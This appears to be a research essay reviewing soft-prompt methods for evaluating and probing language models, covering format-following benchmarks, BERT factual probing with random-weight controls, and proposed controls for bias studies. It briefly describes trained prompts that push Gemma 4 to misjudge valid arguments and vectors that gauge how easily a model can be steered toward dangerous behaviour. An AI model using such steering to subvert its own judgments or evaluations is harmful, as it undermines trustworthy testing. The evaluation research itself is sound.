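*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) uses soft prompts to measure a model's ability. A model not yet trained to follow instructions may know an answer but lose the point for writing it in the wrong format. In a blog post about the paper, Erkan describes a model that correctly worked out that a girl had 16 seashells, but then repeated the question and answered 8.

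Their remedy is to train ten vectors for 80 steps on about 640 examples from the benchmark's training set, which takes about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters. Across seven models and seven datasets, format-following rose to between 90 and 100 percent, while knowledge, scored separately, stayed flat. The resulting scores also predicted the models' ranking after full instruction training better than scores from ordinary prompts did.

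Measuring knowledge separately is much better evidence than pointing out that the prompt is small, but the measurement is imperfect. On open-ended questions, another language model gave credit if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response. A model that rambles is more likely to include it, so the knowledge score before training may be too high, which could hide a small gain.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation: Measuring Conditional Distance* proposes counting how many trained vectors it takes to produce a behaviour. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is close to what the model already does, and ordinary inputs might trigger it too. With TinyLlama, a small chat model, 16 vectors lowered the loss on general text from 2.334 to 2.296, and 64 lowered it only slightly further, to 2.294. The model's assistant character also changed markedly. Counting vectors could help test how easily a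 model can be pushed into dangerous behaviour, but failing to find a prompt that works doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

### Does the prompt reveal knowledge or add it?

Soft prompts are probably poor at adding new skills to a frozen model, which gives these methods some support. But a model needs no new skill to repeat a common answer. In *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested this by training soft prompts to make BERT complete facts such as "Dante was born in". No fact appeared in both the training and test data, and knowing where Dante was born shouldn't help with John Donne's birthplace. The soft prompts raised accuracy from 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 percent.

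The extra correct answers may not all come from facts BERT learned in pretraining. A simple classifier that used only the training facts and the words in each name got 24.6 percent right. For example, it learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues also trained soft prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which had learned no facts. The prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the model repeat the most common answer.

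They then split the facts into easy ones, which the simple classifier or a randomized BERT trained on the same data could predict, and hard ones, which neither could. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Soft prompt | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Compared with handwritten prompts, soft prompts gained 34 points on easy facts and 9 on hard ones, so they seem to have both brought out some knowledge and added patterns from the training data. The division between easy and hard facts is rough, because BERT may know some of the easy facts, and some hard ones may follow patterns that the controls missed. The added patterns could also cause mistakes. Antarctica was the answer to 72 percent of the examples about continents, and with the soft prompt BERT placed Snowdon,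 a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica. Zhong and colleagues warn that this kind of training tends to produce stereotypes, since a prompt can learn to guess from a name.

Other experiments with random weights had similar results. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prefix trained on a randomized GPT-2 appeared to learn little more than the most common label. Genewein and colleagues did better with their untrained transformer, but only on simple coin flips.

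A soft prompt can also create a general preference for one answer. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained soft prompts to make models call valid arguments invalid. With new wordings and rephrased questions, the prompts reversed 54 to 56 percent of the correct "valid" judgments of Google's Gemma 4, while random vectors of the same size reversed less than 1 percent. The prompts mainly made the model favor the answer "invalid" in general, even when Chen changed which letter stood for it, and did not teach it a different rule of logic.

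This could affect Tian and colleagues' results too. If a prompt makes a model favour "negative" in general, sentences already near the borderline will change first. Two prompts could then produce different gaps between groups even if the model's associations were the same. Several controls would help show where the gaps come from.

| Control | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Train the prompt on a copy of the model with random weights | Any consistent gap must come from the training data or the test sentences |
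| Train a simple word-based classifier on the same tweets or reviews | Gaps that also appear here don't require anything from pretraining |
| Swap or remove the names of groups in the training data | A gap that changes depends on what the data associates with those groups |
| Use random vectors of the same size as the trained prompt | Gaps that also appear here don't depend on what the prompt learned |
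| Raise or lower the score of one label for every sentence | A gap that changes easily may reflect a general preference for that label |

Tian and colleagues used both tweets and film reviews, which is a partial check, but the two datasets could contain the same stereotypes. The control with random weights can also fail to reveal patterns in the data, because a model with random weights is hard to steer. AutoPrompt got no facts right with the randomized BERT, but with the pretrained BERT it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time for six kinds of fact.
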